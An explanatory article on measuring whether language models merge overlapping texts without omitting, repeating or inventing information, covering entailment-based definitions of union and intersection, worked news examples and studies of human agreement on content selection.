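# Measuring whether language models merge overlapping texts without losing or inventing information

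## What merging texts involves and how it can go wrong

Merging texts, or consolidation, means combining information from several texts into one text that includes repeated information only once. It is useful when several people write about the same thing. If two newspapers cover the same fire, or a dozen websites explain how to get rid of weeds, a reader who wants all the information has to reread the same points to find the few that differ. Language models, which are programs that learn to generate text from very large collections of it, now do much of this work. A correct merge keeps every piece of information that the task calls for, gives each piece once and adds nothing. A merged text can read well and still fail on any of these counts, so someone has to compare it with its sources, and much of the research is about how to do that.

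### Where merging happens

News summaries were an early use of text merging. In the early 2000s Columbia University ran Newsblaster, a website that gathered articles from 30 news sites each day and grouped the ones about the same event. *Sentence Fusion for Multidocument News Summarization* (Barzilay and McKeown, 2005) describes the program that then wrote a short summary of each group.

Most people now encounter merged texts in web search. Google says its AI Overviews, generated answers shown above the list of links, reach more than two billion users, a figure cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). Xu and colleagues issued 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026, and an Overview appeared for 13.7% of them and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. AI Mode, Google's more conversational search, accounted for 6.8% of searches in October 2026, according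 to data from the analytics firm Similarweb reported in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026).

These answers draw on several pages at once. Google explains in its guide for website owners that the model may run related searches alongside the user's own, a technique it calls query fan-out. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, the extra searches might cover herbicides, weeding without chemicals and prevention. The model then writes its answer from the results and links to pages that support it, according to Google documentation quoted in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026). Pages about weeds repeat each other a great deal, so the model has to merge them.

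AI agents that write research reports take this further. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, in this case searching, reading and searching again before it writes. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's Deep Search also uses query fan-out, and that Robby Stein of Google describes the system as running multiple queries and combining the results into a single response.

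Merging can also produce training data. In *One Reference or Many?*, Chitale, Shetye and colleagues (2026) merged the peer reviews of each of 36,537 scientific papers into a single review, to train models that write reviews. They also measured how much several valid texts about the same thing differ from each other, on a scale where 0 means identical content and 1 means as much variety as in a random draw of texts. Translations of the same sentence scored 0.15, reviews of the same paper 0.61, and replies in a dialogue 0.92. Merging is worthwhile in the middle range, where texts share some content but also differ.

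*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) compares the clauses in pairs of texts, such as two accounts of one event. Two clauses overlap if they give compatible information about the same fact, as when one article reports that a bill passed the Senate with bipartisan support and another reports that senators of both parties voted for it. They conflict if they make incompatible claims about that fact. A clause is unique if it has no counterpart in the other text. Across 22,558 pairs of news articles and peer reviews, the average pair had about eight overlapping pairs of clauses, two conflicting pairs, and 19 or 20 unique clauses in each text. Hossain and Karmaker mostly dropped pairs of texts in which they found no overlap or no conflict, so conflicts are probably rarer in everyday reading than these averages suggest. Even so, a writer merging two such texts has mostly unique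 material to keep and a smaller amount of repetition to find and remove.

### Choosing content and combining it

A request such as "summarize these articles" involves two tasks. The first is content selection, which means deciding what information from the sources belongs in the output, given the reader, the purpose and the space available. The second is merging the selected information without losing, repeating or distorting any of it. In *Revisiting Sentence Union Generation as a Testbed for Text Consolidation*, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) argue that the two tasks should be studied separately, because selection is often subjective and merging is much less so.

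Newsblaster typically found at least 20 clusters of similar sentences in an average group of nine articles, but its summaries seldom ran to more than seven sentences. It therefore left out most clusters through selection, which is not a merging error.

Some researchers choose the content for the model. In one of the tasks in *The Power of Summary-Source Alignments* (2024), the model receives documents with passages already marked (22.6 on average) and has to write a text with all the marked information and nothing else. *Multi-Review Fusion-in-Context* (2024) also separates choosing content from combining it, and notes that earlier work on combining content had largely dealt with whole sentences rather than parts of them.

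Merging can also come before selection. *LOOMSUM* (2026), a system that summarizes long documents with tables, first merges claims, but only if they express the same thing and agree on details such as the entity, the quantity and the reporting period. A separate planning step then selects the merged claims that go into the summary.

A language model given the articles and a one-line instruction does the whole task in one step, without recording which facts it excluded. If a fact is missing, readers can't tell from the summary whether the model excluded it as unimportant or lost it while combining two sentences.

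### A fire at a supermarket

Hirsch and colleagues give an example short enough to check by eye, a pair of sentences from the news. One begins "The fire has destroyed a large section of the store" and later includes the clause "fire crews and investigators are still on the scene". The other is "A fire has badly damaged the Waitrose supermarket in Wellington's High Street."

The correct result is their union, a merged text that contains all the information in both sentences, adds nothing, and repeats nothing. Hirsch and colleagues give a union that keeps the first sentence but replaces "the store" with "the Waitrose supermarket in Wellington's High Street". Two phrases are dropped without losing information, because a supermarket is a store, and a fire that has destroyed a large section of a building has badly damaged it.

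Other wordings with the same content would work equally well, such as "The fire has destroyed a large part of the Waitrose supermarket in Wellington's High Street, where fire crews and investigators remain." The table shows four ways the merge can go wrong. The faulty sentences are invented examples, not model output.

| Fault | Spoiled version |
|---|---|
| Omission | The fire has destroyed a large part of the Waitrose supermarket in Wellington's High Street, where fire crews remain. |
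| Hallucination | An electrical fire has destroyed a large part of the Waitrose supermarket in Wellington's High Street, where fire crews and investigators remain. |
| Redundancy | The fire has badly damaged the Waitrose supermarket in Wellington's High Street and destroyed a large part of the store, where fire crews and investigators remain. |
| Wrong attachment | The fire has destroyed a large part of Wellington's High Street, and fire crews and investigators remain at the Waitrose supermarket. |

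The version with the omission leaves out the investigators, which a reader could notice only by checking the sources. The hallucination, content that the sources do not support, is a single word. It is plausible, since supermarkets have many refrigerators, but even if it were true it would be a merging error, because neither source gives a cause. The redundant version describes the same damage twice in different words, "badly damaged" and "destroyed a large part", and a hurried reader might take the supermarket and the store for two buildings.

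The wrong attachment is the worst of the four errors. All its details come from the sources, but it has the fire destroying the street instead of the supermarket, which turns a local fire into a disaster. It counts against the merge twice, because it loses the true fact about the supermarket and adds a false one about the street.

### The words for scoring a merge

Hirsch and colleagues phrase the main criteria as plain questions to a reader. Coverage is whether the merged text has all the information it should, faithfulness is whether it has only information the sources support, and redundancy is whether it repeats any information, even in different words. An omission lowers coverage, a hallucination lowers faithfulness, and a wrong attachment usually lowers both.

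A score on one criterion means little without the others. Pasting the two fire sentences one after the other achieves perfect coverage and faithfulness without merging anything. Copying only the first sentence is faithful and avoids repetition, but leaves out the supermarket's name and address.

People usually apply these criteria to information units, small statements that a reader can check one at a time, such as "Investigators are at the scene". They use entailment to compare statements that are worded differently. Text A entails text B if a reader who accepts A would conclude that B is true. "A fire damaged a supermarket" entails "a fire damaged a store", but the reverse does not hold, since the store might not be a supermarket. The formal definition of a union also uses entailment.

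Scoring also requires a standard and a scorer. A reference is a merged text that a person has written to serve as the standard. Other wordings can be just as correct, as the two versions of the fire union show, so a program that only counts words shared with the reference will mark down a good merge for its phrasing. The scorer may be a person or a model judge, which is a language model that researchers prompt to score another model's output.

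To build their collection, Hossain and Karmaker had three language models vote on whether each proposed overlap or conflict was real, with the majority deciding. On a sample of 120 pairs of texts, people agreed with the resulting items 83.2% to 96.2% of the time, depending on the type of item. Agreement was lowest for conflicts. One of the three voters, GPT-4.1-mini, had also proposed many of the candidates, so it was judging some of its own proposals.

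Researchers often use two statistics to check scorers against each other. Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

### Sentence fusion for the news

Work on the problem began decades before today's language models. Systems that summarized several news articles used to copy whole sentences, including details that only one article had. Barzilay and McKeown wanted a program that could write a new sentence from parts of several existing ones, a technique they called sentence fusion. Their version kept the information that most of the sentences shared, because they reasoned that repetition across sources helps to identify what is important and accurate.

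One of their examples is a group of three sentences about a clash between Palestinians and Israeli forces. Individual sentences referred to the building of an embankment, the army's regret at the loss of life and a commander's claim of self-defence. The program reduced the three sentences to "Palestinians fired an antitank missile at a bulldozer."

The program first parsed each sentence into a tree that shows which words depend on which. It then looked for matching parts across the trees, counting synonyms and known paraphrases as matches, and chose the sentence most similar to the others as the base. It added phrases from the other sentences if at least half of the group contained them, and cut parts of the base that the others lacked if the sentence stayed grammatical without them. Finally, it generated up to 20,000 possible wordings and used word statistics from news articles to pick one.

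So the method selected content based on agreement between sources. The strictest form of that rule produces the intersection, a merged text with only the information that all the sources share. For the supermarket fire, the intersection is roughly "a fire has badly damaged a store". Under this rule, it is correct to omit the name, the street, the fire crews and the investigators. The idea is still in use. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025) includes a prompt instructing a language model to write what five texts agree on, to use the most frequent word where they differ, and to abstain if they have too little in common.

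Barzilay and McKeown tested their program on 100 groups of sentences against references written by one person. The program scored 68% on a measure that combines missing and surplus content, while a second person who did the same task scored 96%. Barzilay and McKeown could not calculate kappa for the two people because there is no obvious way to estimate how often people writing freely would produce the same content by chance.

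Some of the program's mistakes were crude. For example, its automatically compiled dictionary listed "five" and "six" as paraphrases, so it reported that a grenade attack on a church had killed six people instead of five. It also made a kind of mistake that people still look for in the output of language models. One source sentence described a government study that was halted the previous summer after it found higher risks of breast cancer, heart attacks and strokes in women on a combined hormone pill. The other described research that linked hormone therapy to dementia. The program fused them into a sentence saying that the government had halted its study after finding a risk of dementia. Barzilay and McKeown explain that the program had too little information about what the terms referred to, so it failed to distinguish the two studies. Every word of the false sentence came from one of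 the sources, so a check for unfamiliar words would have missed the error.

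## The exact definition of a correct merge

To catch an error like the one about dementia, a checker has to compare what the texts mean. Hirsch and colleagues do this by defining the union through entailment. A sentence u has the right content for a union of two sentences, s1 and s2, if it passes three tests:

- u entails s1.
- u entails s2.
- s1 and s2, read one after the other, entail u.

The tests that start from u check coverage, and the test that starts from the sources checks faithfulness.

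Among the faulty fire sentences, the one that omits the investigators does not entail the source that mentions them. The sources do not entail the one with "an electrical fire". The one in which the fire destroys part of the High Street fails all three tests, but the one that describes the same damage twice passes all of them.

### Fixed content, free wording

Suppose two people merge the same pair of sentences, one writing u and the other v, and both results meet the definition. Then u entails both s1 and s2, which together entail v, so u entails v. By the same argument, v entails u. Two correct unions therefore contain the same information, even if they have few words in common. Hirsch and colleagues do not state this proof, but it supports their view that the content of a union is objective. Two good summaries of one article, by contrast, can include different facts, in which case neither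 entails the other.

However, the two sentences pasted together also pass all of these tests, because the pasted text entails each sentence and is identical to the sources. Every correct union has the same content as the pasted text, so no test of content alone could distinguish a union from pasted text. Requiring a single sentence, as Hirsch and colleagues do, hardly helps, because a writer can join the two sentences with "and".

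Hirsch and colleagues therefore add a second condition, a ban on redundancy. For example, they count "overnight" as redundant in "Thursday overnight at 2:09am" because the time already shows that it was night. Entailment can also help to find such repetition, although they do not propose it. If a checker removes a phrase and the rest still entails the whole sentence, the phrase was redundant.

### The intersection, and why strict logic fails it

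The intersection, the text with only the shared information, has a similar definition. A sentence i is the intersection of s1 and s2 if s1 entails i, s2 entails i, and i entails every other text that both sources entail. The last requirement, called maximality, means that i must be the most informative text that both sources support. Without it, "something happened in a building" would pass as the intersection of the two fire sentences, because both entail it.

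An earlier definition lacked this requirement. Thadani and McKeown (2011), in *Towards Strict Sentence Intersection*, asked only that every input sentence entail the output, so they had to check for missing information another way. They used the set theory law that the intersection of A with the union of A and B is A. They gave their program a news sentence and a human-written union of that sentence and another. A perfect program would return the original news sentence.

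Even with maximality, the definition has an odd consequence. The derivation is not from Hirsch and colleagues, but it uses only their definition and ordinary logic. It starts with the sentence "s1 or s2", which for the supermarket would be "Either the fire has destroyed much of the store, where fire crews and investigators remain, or a fire has badly damaged the Waitrose supermarket in Wellington's High Street."

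An "or" sentence is true whenever one of its halves is true, so s1 and s2 each entail "s1 or s2". This sentence also meets the maximality requirement, because if it is true, at least one source is true, and so is any text that both sources entail. "s1 or s2" is therefore a correct intersection, although nobody would accept it as a summary of what two reports have in common. The sensible answer, "a fire has badly damaged a store", fails the maximality requirement because it does not entail "s1 or s2", since the fire could have been in a different store in a different town.

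This comes from the logic itself, and the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked out the underlying result in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952). They treated the information in a sentence as the set of possible situations that it rules out. Their example was a census of three people, each male or female and young or old, which has 64 possible outcomes. "The first person is male" rules out 32 of them, and so does "the second person is male". Both statements rule out the 16 outcomes in which the first two people are female, and "the first person or the second person is male" rules out exactly those 16. By this measure, the two statements share half their information, although they are about different people and an editor would find nothing to merge.

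The union has no such problem. In strict logic it is "s1 and s2", which is clumsy but says what it should.

### Everyday entailment

The definition of the intersection works only if entailment means what a reader would actually conclude. Someone who reads that a fire has destroyed part of a store does not conclude that either this is true or a fire has damaged a supermarket in Wellington. In this sense, the sources do not entail "s1 or s2", so that statement is not an intersection, and a correct intersection does not have to entail it.

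Researchers usually define entailment in this everyday way. NIST, the US standards agency, ran a competition for programs that detect entailment. The competition's rules, *6th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2010* (2010), use the already standard definition that a text T entails a statement H if someone who reads T would typically conclude that H is "most likely true".

Korman, Mack and colleagues found counterexamples to this definition in *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018). For example, "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" entails that Charles does not have an extreme fear of bathing, but hardly any reader would think of that. They propose instead that T entails H if a typical reader would be justified in inferring H from T, whether or not the reader does so. This definition handles the bath example, but it also allows "s1 or s2" again, since a reader of s1 would be justified in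 inferring it.

There may be a more principled way to exclude "s1 or s2". *Disjunctive Parts*, a chapter on the work of the philosopher Kit Fine, describes his distinction between entailment and containment, which ordinary logic treats as one relation. A statement entails any "or" sentence that has it as one half, but does not contain that sentence. An "and" sentence does contain each of its halves. If shared information had to be contained in both sources, "s1 or s2" would not qualify, whatever readers might conclude. Hirsch and colleagues stay with entailment, which is easier to ask annotators about.

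Everyday entailment also weakens the proof that any two correct unions have the same content. The proof assumes that a text which entails s1 and entails s2 also entails the two together. This can fail when the standard is "most likely true". Given a list of everyone who entered a million-ticket raffle, each person on it most likely lost, but they did not all lose. Korman and colleagues leave likelihood out of their definition for a simpler reason, that "John entered a million-ticket raffle" should not entail that John lost.

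The proof also assumes that entailment is transitive, meaning that if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. Korman and colleagues argue that everyday entailment is not transitive. Each line of a long mathematical proof may follow easily from the previous one, but an ordinary reader who sees only the axioms would not conclude the theorem. The proof about unions has two links, from u to the sources and from the sources to v, so transitivity should seldom fail with short news sentences. Repeated merging, in which each result becomes a source for the next, makes the chain longer.

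Finally, extra text can cancel an everyday entailment. Korman and colleagues quote a children's book in which "And the tree was happy" is followed by "But not really." Two texts pasted together therefore entail both originals only if neither cancels part of the other. Hirsch and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by letting annotators skip pairs that contradict each other.

A model judge may also have trouble with chains of entailment. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tested whether language models assign consistent probabilities to logically related statements. In all three model families tested, consistency on transitivity and on implications from a specific fact to a broader one often fell as models got larger. The paper cautions that this does not make larger models worse reasoners overall, and probabilities are not the same as the verdicts of a model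 prompted to judge. Still, the finding is a reason to run each entailment test separately instead of deducing one verdict from two others.

### Where union and intersection come from

Marsi and Krahmer (2005), in *Explorations in Sentence Fusion*, brought the two ideas into sentence fusion. They wanted question-answering programs to combine several incomplete answers into a fuller one. For the question "What causes RSI?" (repetitive strain injury), one answer might be that it can be caused by repeating the same movements many times an hour or day, and another that it is generally caused by a mixture of poor ergonomics, stress and poor posture. Marsi and Krahmer merged these into one sentence listing all the causes, and compared this to taking the union of sets. They compared the opposite process, which produces a more general answer, to taking an intersection.

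Marsi and Krahmer's merged answer says that RSI "can be caused by" all these things. It is not quite a union by the later definition, because the second answer said "generally", which can't be inferred from the merged sentence. This was not a mistake by their own standard, since they did not define the union through entailment, but it shows how small an omission the tests can detect.

To merge two sentences, a program has to know how their parts relate. Marsi and Krahmer distinguished five relations between phrases, with examples from *The Little Prince*, which they studied in two Dutch translations:

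- One phrase equals another if the words are the same, apart from their order.
- It restates the other if it gives the same information in different words, as "a drawing of a boa-constrictor snake" does for "a drawing of a boa-constrictor".
- It specifies the other if it is more specific, as "the planet B 612" is compared with "the planet".
- It generalizes the other if it is less specific.
- It intersects the other if they share some information but each also has some of its own, as with "Jupiter and Mars" and "Mars and Venus".

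After practising on ten sentences, they each labelled the first chapter separately and reached a kappa of 0.77 on the relations. Kappa rose to 0.92 after they discussed their differences and corrected mistakes. People can therefore recognize these relations fairly reliably, at least in two translations of the same book, which are much more alike than most news reports are.

Thadani and McKeown credit the distinction between union and intersection to Marsi and Krahmer and to a 2008 paper by Krahmer and others. They describe the intersection as a text that every input entails and the union as a text that entails every input. Each description covers only half of what a correct merge needs, because an intersection could still leave out most of the shared information and a union could still include invented facts. Hirsch and colleagues added maximality for the intersection and the faithfulness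 test for the union.

Later research extended the intersection from single sentences to whole texts. In *Benchmarking LLMs on the Semantic Overlap Summarization Task*, Salvador, Bansal and colleagues (2024) had 15 language models summarize only what two narratives had in common.

### Three relations in one example

Hirsch and colleagues reduce the relations to three: two pieces of information are equivalent, one is more specific than the other, or they are unrelated. They illustrate these with two news sentences about the US Army. The first reports that on March 1st Army Secretary Harvey fired Major General Weightman, the chief of the Walter Reed medical center, because the army had lost trust and confidence in him. The second reports that Army Secretary Francis Harvey has resigned, and mentions that he dismissed General George Weightman, the Walter Reed commander, "the previous Thursday".

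The table lists the pieces. The relations and the union come from Hirsch and colleagues, and the last column follows from the definition of the intersection.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Relation | Union | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army Secretary | Army Secretary | Equivalent | Either, once | Either, once |
| Harvey | Francis Harvey | Second is more specific | Francis Harvey | Harvey |
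| Weightman | George Weightman | Second is more specific | George Weightman | Weightman |
| Major General | General | First is more specific | Major General | General |
| Chief of Walter Reed | Walter Reed commander | Equivalent | Either, once | Either, once |
| fired | dismissed | Equivalent | Either, once | Either, once |
| On March 1st | the previous Thursday | Equivalent if the reader knows the publication date | Either, once | Either, once |
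| because the army had lost trust and confidence in him | (nothing) | Unrelated | Keep | Drop |
| (nothing) | has resigned himself | Unrelated | Keep | Drop |

The union that Hirsch and colleagues give is the second sentence with "Major" added before "General" and the reason for the dismissal added after "the previous Thursday". The intersection would be something like "Army Secretary Harvey dismissed General Weightman, the Walter Reed commander, the previous Thursday."

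When one piece is more specific than the other, a union should keep the specific piece and an intersection should keep the general one. A union that keeps both repeats itself, and one that keeps only the general piece loses information. An intersection has to leave out the details because only one source supports them. Sometimes neither source contains a general word suitable for the intersection. In one of Thadani and McKeown's examples, a British minister says in one sentence that an inquiry will go wherever the police take it, and in the other that it will expand beyond Britain. Their program replaced "go" and "expand" with a more general verb and wrote that the inquiry "would change".

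The table has no row for pairs that intersect in Marsi and Krahmer's sense, because cutting them into smaller pieces leaves no intersecting pairs. For example, "Jupiter and Mars" and "Mars and Venus" become one equivalent pair ("Mars" in both) and two unrelated pieces ("Jupiter" and "Venus"), so the union is "Jupiter, Mars and Venus".

A merge can contain the right pieces and still be wrong. "Harvey has resigned because the army had lost trust and confidence in him" uses material from both sentences, but it attaches the reason to the resignation instead of the dismissal. The relation between two pieces determines which to keep, but the writer also has to keep track of what each piece is about.

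In a sample of 30 sentence pairs, Hirsch and colleagues counted the relations that are hard to spot because the wording differs. For every ten pairs, they found an average of 21 cases in which two pieces were equivalent and 17 in which one was more specific than the other, such as "supermarket" and "store". Merging a typical pair therefore requires recognizing about four such relations, and a mistake in any of them can cause an omission or a repetition.

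### Where the definition is hard to apply

News sentences also contain things that the three relations do not settle. Hirsch and colleagues looked for four of them in a sample of 50 cases and found at least one in 16 cases. Attribution, or saying who reported something, came up in 12 cases, relative dates in four and world knowledge in two. The fourth, combining a report written before an event with one written after it, did not come up. The annotators, who wrote the unions, had instructions for all four.

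**Attribution and quotation.** In one pair of sentences about a video of a woman's killing in Brooklyn, the first attributes its information to the New York *Daily News*. The second adds, citing the video, that the woman was picking up her daughter from school. A merged sentence that puts everything after "according to the Daily News" fails on faithfulness, because neither source says that the newspaper reported the detail about the daughter. It may also fail on coverage, since a newspaper can report something false. Hirsch and colleagues nevertheless allowed annotators to extend an attribution like this whenever it seemed reasonable. Some of their references may therefore fail a strict check, and a model that keeps the attributions separate could lose points for attributing information more precisely than the reference does.

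They were stricter about quotations. Adding information to a quotation attributes words to the speaker that they didn't say, so they reviewed by hand every union containing a quotation that was in neither source. They did the same for sentences in the first person.

**Relative dates.** "Yesterday" is precise only if the reader knows when the text was written. Annotators were to assume that they knew the publication date, so "yesterday" and "Monday" could be equivalent, while "yesterday" was more specific than "earlier this month". This is why the Weightman union can drop "March 1st". Keeping it would have been safer, because a reader without the publication date can't tell when the dismissal happened, and for that reader the union fails the coverage test.

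The meaning of a verb's tense also depends on the publication date. NIST told its annotators that "The glaciers are retreating in the Antarctic" entails that ice is melting there, but that a sentence about ice shelves melting 9,000 years ago does not.

**World knowledge.** Annotators were to assume common knowledge, such as whether "Paris" means the French capital or the city in Texas. But common knowledge varies by reader. Korman and colleagues point out that New Zealanders will infer from "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" that Rudd is from New Zealand, and that most other people won't. They conclude that entailment is relative to a group of readers. The union is therefore relative too. If one source says that Rudd is from Tauranga and another that he is from New Zealand, a merge can leave out the country for New Zealanders but should keep it for most other readers.

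The definition must also limit how much background knowledge readers can use. If they could use anything they know, the sources would entail every well-known fact, and a model could add such facts without being marked unfaithful. Under NIST's rule, readers can combine background knowledge with the text, but a statement doesn't count as entailed if it follows from background knowledge alone. So a sentence about an event in Paris can support the statement that the event was in France, but not the statement that France has a president.

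Hirsch and colleagues give the example of Martha Stewart's release from prison. One source reports what she said after leaving, while an earlier one says she is expected to leave on Friday. Annotators were to use the past tense, because the union is written after the event. This is sensible, since a union that kept every outdated expectation would be accurate but tiresome to read. However, it departs from the definition, because "she left prison" does not entail that anyone had expected her to leave on a particular day.

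Such pairs are probably more common in the news than their absence from the sample suggests. Annotators could skip a pair if its union would be unnatural, for example because past and future tenses clashed. In a separate sample of 30 skipped pairs, seven were skipped as unnatural.

### Facts that need both sources

The faithfulness test accepts any statement that s1 and s2 together entail, even if neither entails it alone. The Weightman union contains several such statements. For example, the full name "Major General George Weightman" appears in neither source. Neither source includes the full claim that Francis Harvey dismissed him because of lost trust, since one lacks Harvey's first name and the other lacks the reason. These statements follow only if the reader assumes that both sentences describe the same men and the same dismissal. Barzilay and McKeown's program produced a false statement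 by combining details from two different medical studies in a similar way.

A checker who compares each statement with one source at a time will reject joint facts even when they are correct. NIST's rules have this effect because the task was to judge individual sentences. One sentence quotes someone as saying that a trial of the writer Orhan Pamuk "is expected to start on December 16". Another document confirmed that the trial started then, but the rules barred annotators from using that document, so they had to decide that the sentence did not entail that Pamuk went to court on that date. A union of both documents could correctly say that the trial started on December 16.

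Joint facts can also be new conclusions. Suppose one report says that two people died inside a building, and another says that three other people died in the street outside. Together they entail that five people died. If a merged text gives only the total, it fails on coverage, because the reader can't tell where the people died. "Five people died, two inside the building and three outside" passes all three entailment tests. The total is redundant, since the rest of the sentence entails it, but many readers would want it anyway. Everyday entailment includes simple steps like adding two and three, but not a conclusion that takes a page of argument.

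Whether the total counts as information depends on the definition of information, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel considered several that differ on this point. If information is the set of situations that a text rules out, the total adds nothing, because the two reports together already rule out every situation in which the number is not five. If information is all the statements that a text implies, the two reports together contain information that neither contains alone, including the statement "five people died". Carnap and Bar-Hillel chose the first definition, mainly because it made amounts of information simpler to calculate. Scoring a merged text statement by statement is closer to the second. A researcher who does this has to decide whether a correct total should earn credit, since the definition of the union neither requires it nor counts it as a hallucination.

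## Telling merging errors from choices about what to include

When a model's summary of the supermarket fire does not mention the investigators, the summary alone does not show whether the omission is a choice about what to include or a merging error. Comparing it with a reference summary that mentions them shows only that the reference's writer thought they belonged there. The more people agree about what belongs in a summary, the more useful this comparison is.

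### People disagree about what is important

Daumé and Marcu (2004), in *Generic Sentence Fusion is an Ill-Defined Summarization Task*, tested this on pairs of sentences. They used computer product reviews from Ziff-Davis, each with an abstract by a professional writer. They randomly chose 50 abstract sentences that each drew on exactly two sentences of the review, and used each abstract sentence as the reference for merging its two source sentences.

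Eight people, all familiar with computers, then received the 50 pairs without the rest of the reviews. For each pair, they had to write one sentence, about half as long as the original two, that contained the "important" information, but nobody told them what counted as important.

One pair is about AT&T and Digital Equipment Corp. According to the first sentence, after years of going separate and conflicting ways, the companies agreed in June to settle their differences over linking computers to PBXs, which are office telephone exchanges. In the second, the two will jointly develop an interface for both kinds of machine. The reference keeps June and the interface but leaves out the years of conflict. One of the eight people kept the separate paths and left out June. Another kept June and the settlement. A third mentioned the years of working separately, then wrote "AT&T will jointly develop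 an interface between computers and PBXs" without naming Digital.

To compare content rather than wording, Daumé and Marcu divided each source pair into units of information, which they called factoids, and recorded which ones appeared in the reference and in the versions by three of the eight people. Kappa was 0.20, 0.35 and 0.47 for the three pairs of people, and 0.18, 0.19 and 0.25 between each person and the reference. They concluded that there was no measurable agreement about what is important.

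That is a little too strong. They followed a convention under which any kappa below 0.6 means little or no agreement, while *Multi-Review Fusion-in-Context* calls values of 0.49 and 0.42 moderate. Three people are also a small sample. But even moderate agreement is a problem for scoring models against a single reference. On a scale where the reference gets 1, the three people's sentences scored between 0.57 and 0.65, so a model could lose a third of the points just by choosing content as differently as another person would.

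Daumé and Marcu also asked three evaluators to rank 12 versions of each merged sentence: the reference, eight people's sentences and the output of three simple programs. One program, which copied the longer source sentence, had an average rank of 3.37, slightly better than the reference's 3.50. The paper lists average ranks for three of the eight people, all between 2.07 and 2.43. Daumé and Marcu found the program's result disturbing because a system that learned to imitate the references perfectly would rank below one that does no merging.

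The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The evaluators were told to judge grammar and faithfulness to the two source sentences, and a copied sentence has no faults on either criterion. The reference writers had read the whole review, and Daumé and Marcu accepted abstract sentences with up to a fifth of their content unmatched. Some references may therefore contain details found in neither source sentence, and the evaluators would have been right to mark those references down.

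A lack of expertise might explain part of the disagreement, because the eight people knew little about the office technology of the late 1980s. It can't be the whole explanation. For *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), 18 experts rated how important it is for a summary in their own field to answer certain questions, such as what treatment a clinical trial tested. The average correlation between two experts was 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for clinical trials, but only 0.26 for surveys of related work in computational linguistics and 0.16 for discussion sections in astrophysics. (These are rank correlations, so they are not directly comparable with the kappas from 2004.)

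The same study examined 13 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, by asking for summaries of different lengths and checking which information remained in the shortest ones. Each model's choices were very consistent from one run to the next, but they correlated only weakly with the experts' choices. The average correlation was 0.24, compared with 0.22 for a baseline that picked content at random.

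This study suggests that a model's own explanation of why a fact is missing would be of little use. When the models rated the importance of the questions directly, their ratings correlated only 0.33 on average with what they put in their summaries. In one example, doctors rated the importance of a trial's statistical results 5 out of 5 and the model rated it 4, but the model's summaries implied a rating of 2.5.

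### A question narrows the choice

Daumé and Marcu's writers did not know who would read their sentences or why. Krahmer, Marsi and van Pelt (2008), in *Query-based sentence fusion is better defined and leads to more preferred results*, tested whether giving writers a purpose would help. From 100 medical questions, they picked 25 that had at least two answer sentences with some information in common. They asked 44 Dutch speakers to merge each pair of answers, first without seeing the question and then with it. Half of the participants wrote intersections and half wrote unions, so there were four kinds of merged answer, with 550 sentences of each. Another 38 people then ranked four merged answers, one of each kind, for 20 of the questions.

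| Instruction | Mean length in words | Identical results, out of 550 | Mean rank as an answer (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, no question | 15.6 | 73 | 2.71 |
| Intersection, with question | 8.1 | 189 | 2.47 |
| Union, no question | 31.2 | 109 | 2.93 |
| Union, with question | 19.2 | 134 | 1.89 |

When people could see the question, they wrote shorter sentences and more often wrote sentences identical to each other's. The increase in identical sentences was large for intersections but not statistically significant for unions.

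Part of the effect may come from the design. Two people are more likely to write the same eight words than the same 31, whatever they think is relevant. The question also always came second, after the participants had already merged the same answers once. The experiment also differs from the one in 2004. Krahmer and colleagues describe that earlier task as writing an intersection, but Daumé and Marcu had asked for important information, which is vaguer.

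Without a question, the unions in the table were identical more often than the intersections. Length can't explain this, because the unions were twice as long, and longer sentences leave more room for different wording. So "keep everything" seems to be a clearer instruction than "keep what they share".

A question still does not completely determine what to include. One of the 20 was "What is PTSD?" The sources state that post-traumatic stress disorder is a psychological disorder, that a standard diagnostic manual classes it as an anxiety disorder, and that a mental trauma causes it. The person who wrote the union after seeing the question left out the classification. Keeping it would also have been reasonable, since the class of a disorder is part of what it is. If a model left it out, a reader would again not know whether that was a merging error or a choice.

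Amar, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks*, measured how much people agree when they follow the same instruction to select passages, without writing anything. Two annotators marked the passages that matched each of 105 instructions, in texts ranging from news to hotel reviews and computer code. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) agreed with each other somewhat more, at 0.70. People therefore still disagree a good deal about what to select even when the instructions are specific, and a test of merging has to remove that disagreement some other way.

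### Marking the content in advance

One way to tell merging errors from choices about what to include is to ask for the union or the intersection of the texts, because their definitions leave the writer nothing to select. This works well for a pair of sentences, but the union of whole articles is unwieldy. For Hossain and Karmaker's average pair of texts, it would contain nearly 50 pieces of information, which few people would want to read or check.

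Alternatively, someone other than the model can choose what to include. *Controlled Text Reduction* (Slobodkin, Roit and colleagues, 2022) gives the model an article with marked passages and asks for a coherent text with all the marked information. The model may add unmarked information only where the text would not make sense without it.

Marking an article and then writing a new text from the marks is slow, so Slobodkin and colleagues started with news articles that already had summaries written by people. For each fact in a summary, annotators marked the smallest passages in the article that expressed it. The marks show what the summary's writer selected, and the summary serves as a reference for merging exactly those passages. The choice of content is still one person's opinion, but the model is given that choice as input.

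Annotators marked mostly the same words. On average, 82% of the words marked by either of two annotators were marked by both. Most differences arose because the article stated a fact twice and the annotators marked different mentions.

Slobodkin and colleagues trained one model on articles with marks and another on the same kind of articles without them. For ten articles they checked the output fact by fact:

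| | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked facts that the output contains | 27% | 46% |
| Facts in the output that the marked passages support | 30% | 52% |
| Facts in the output that the article supports | 81% | 85% |

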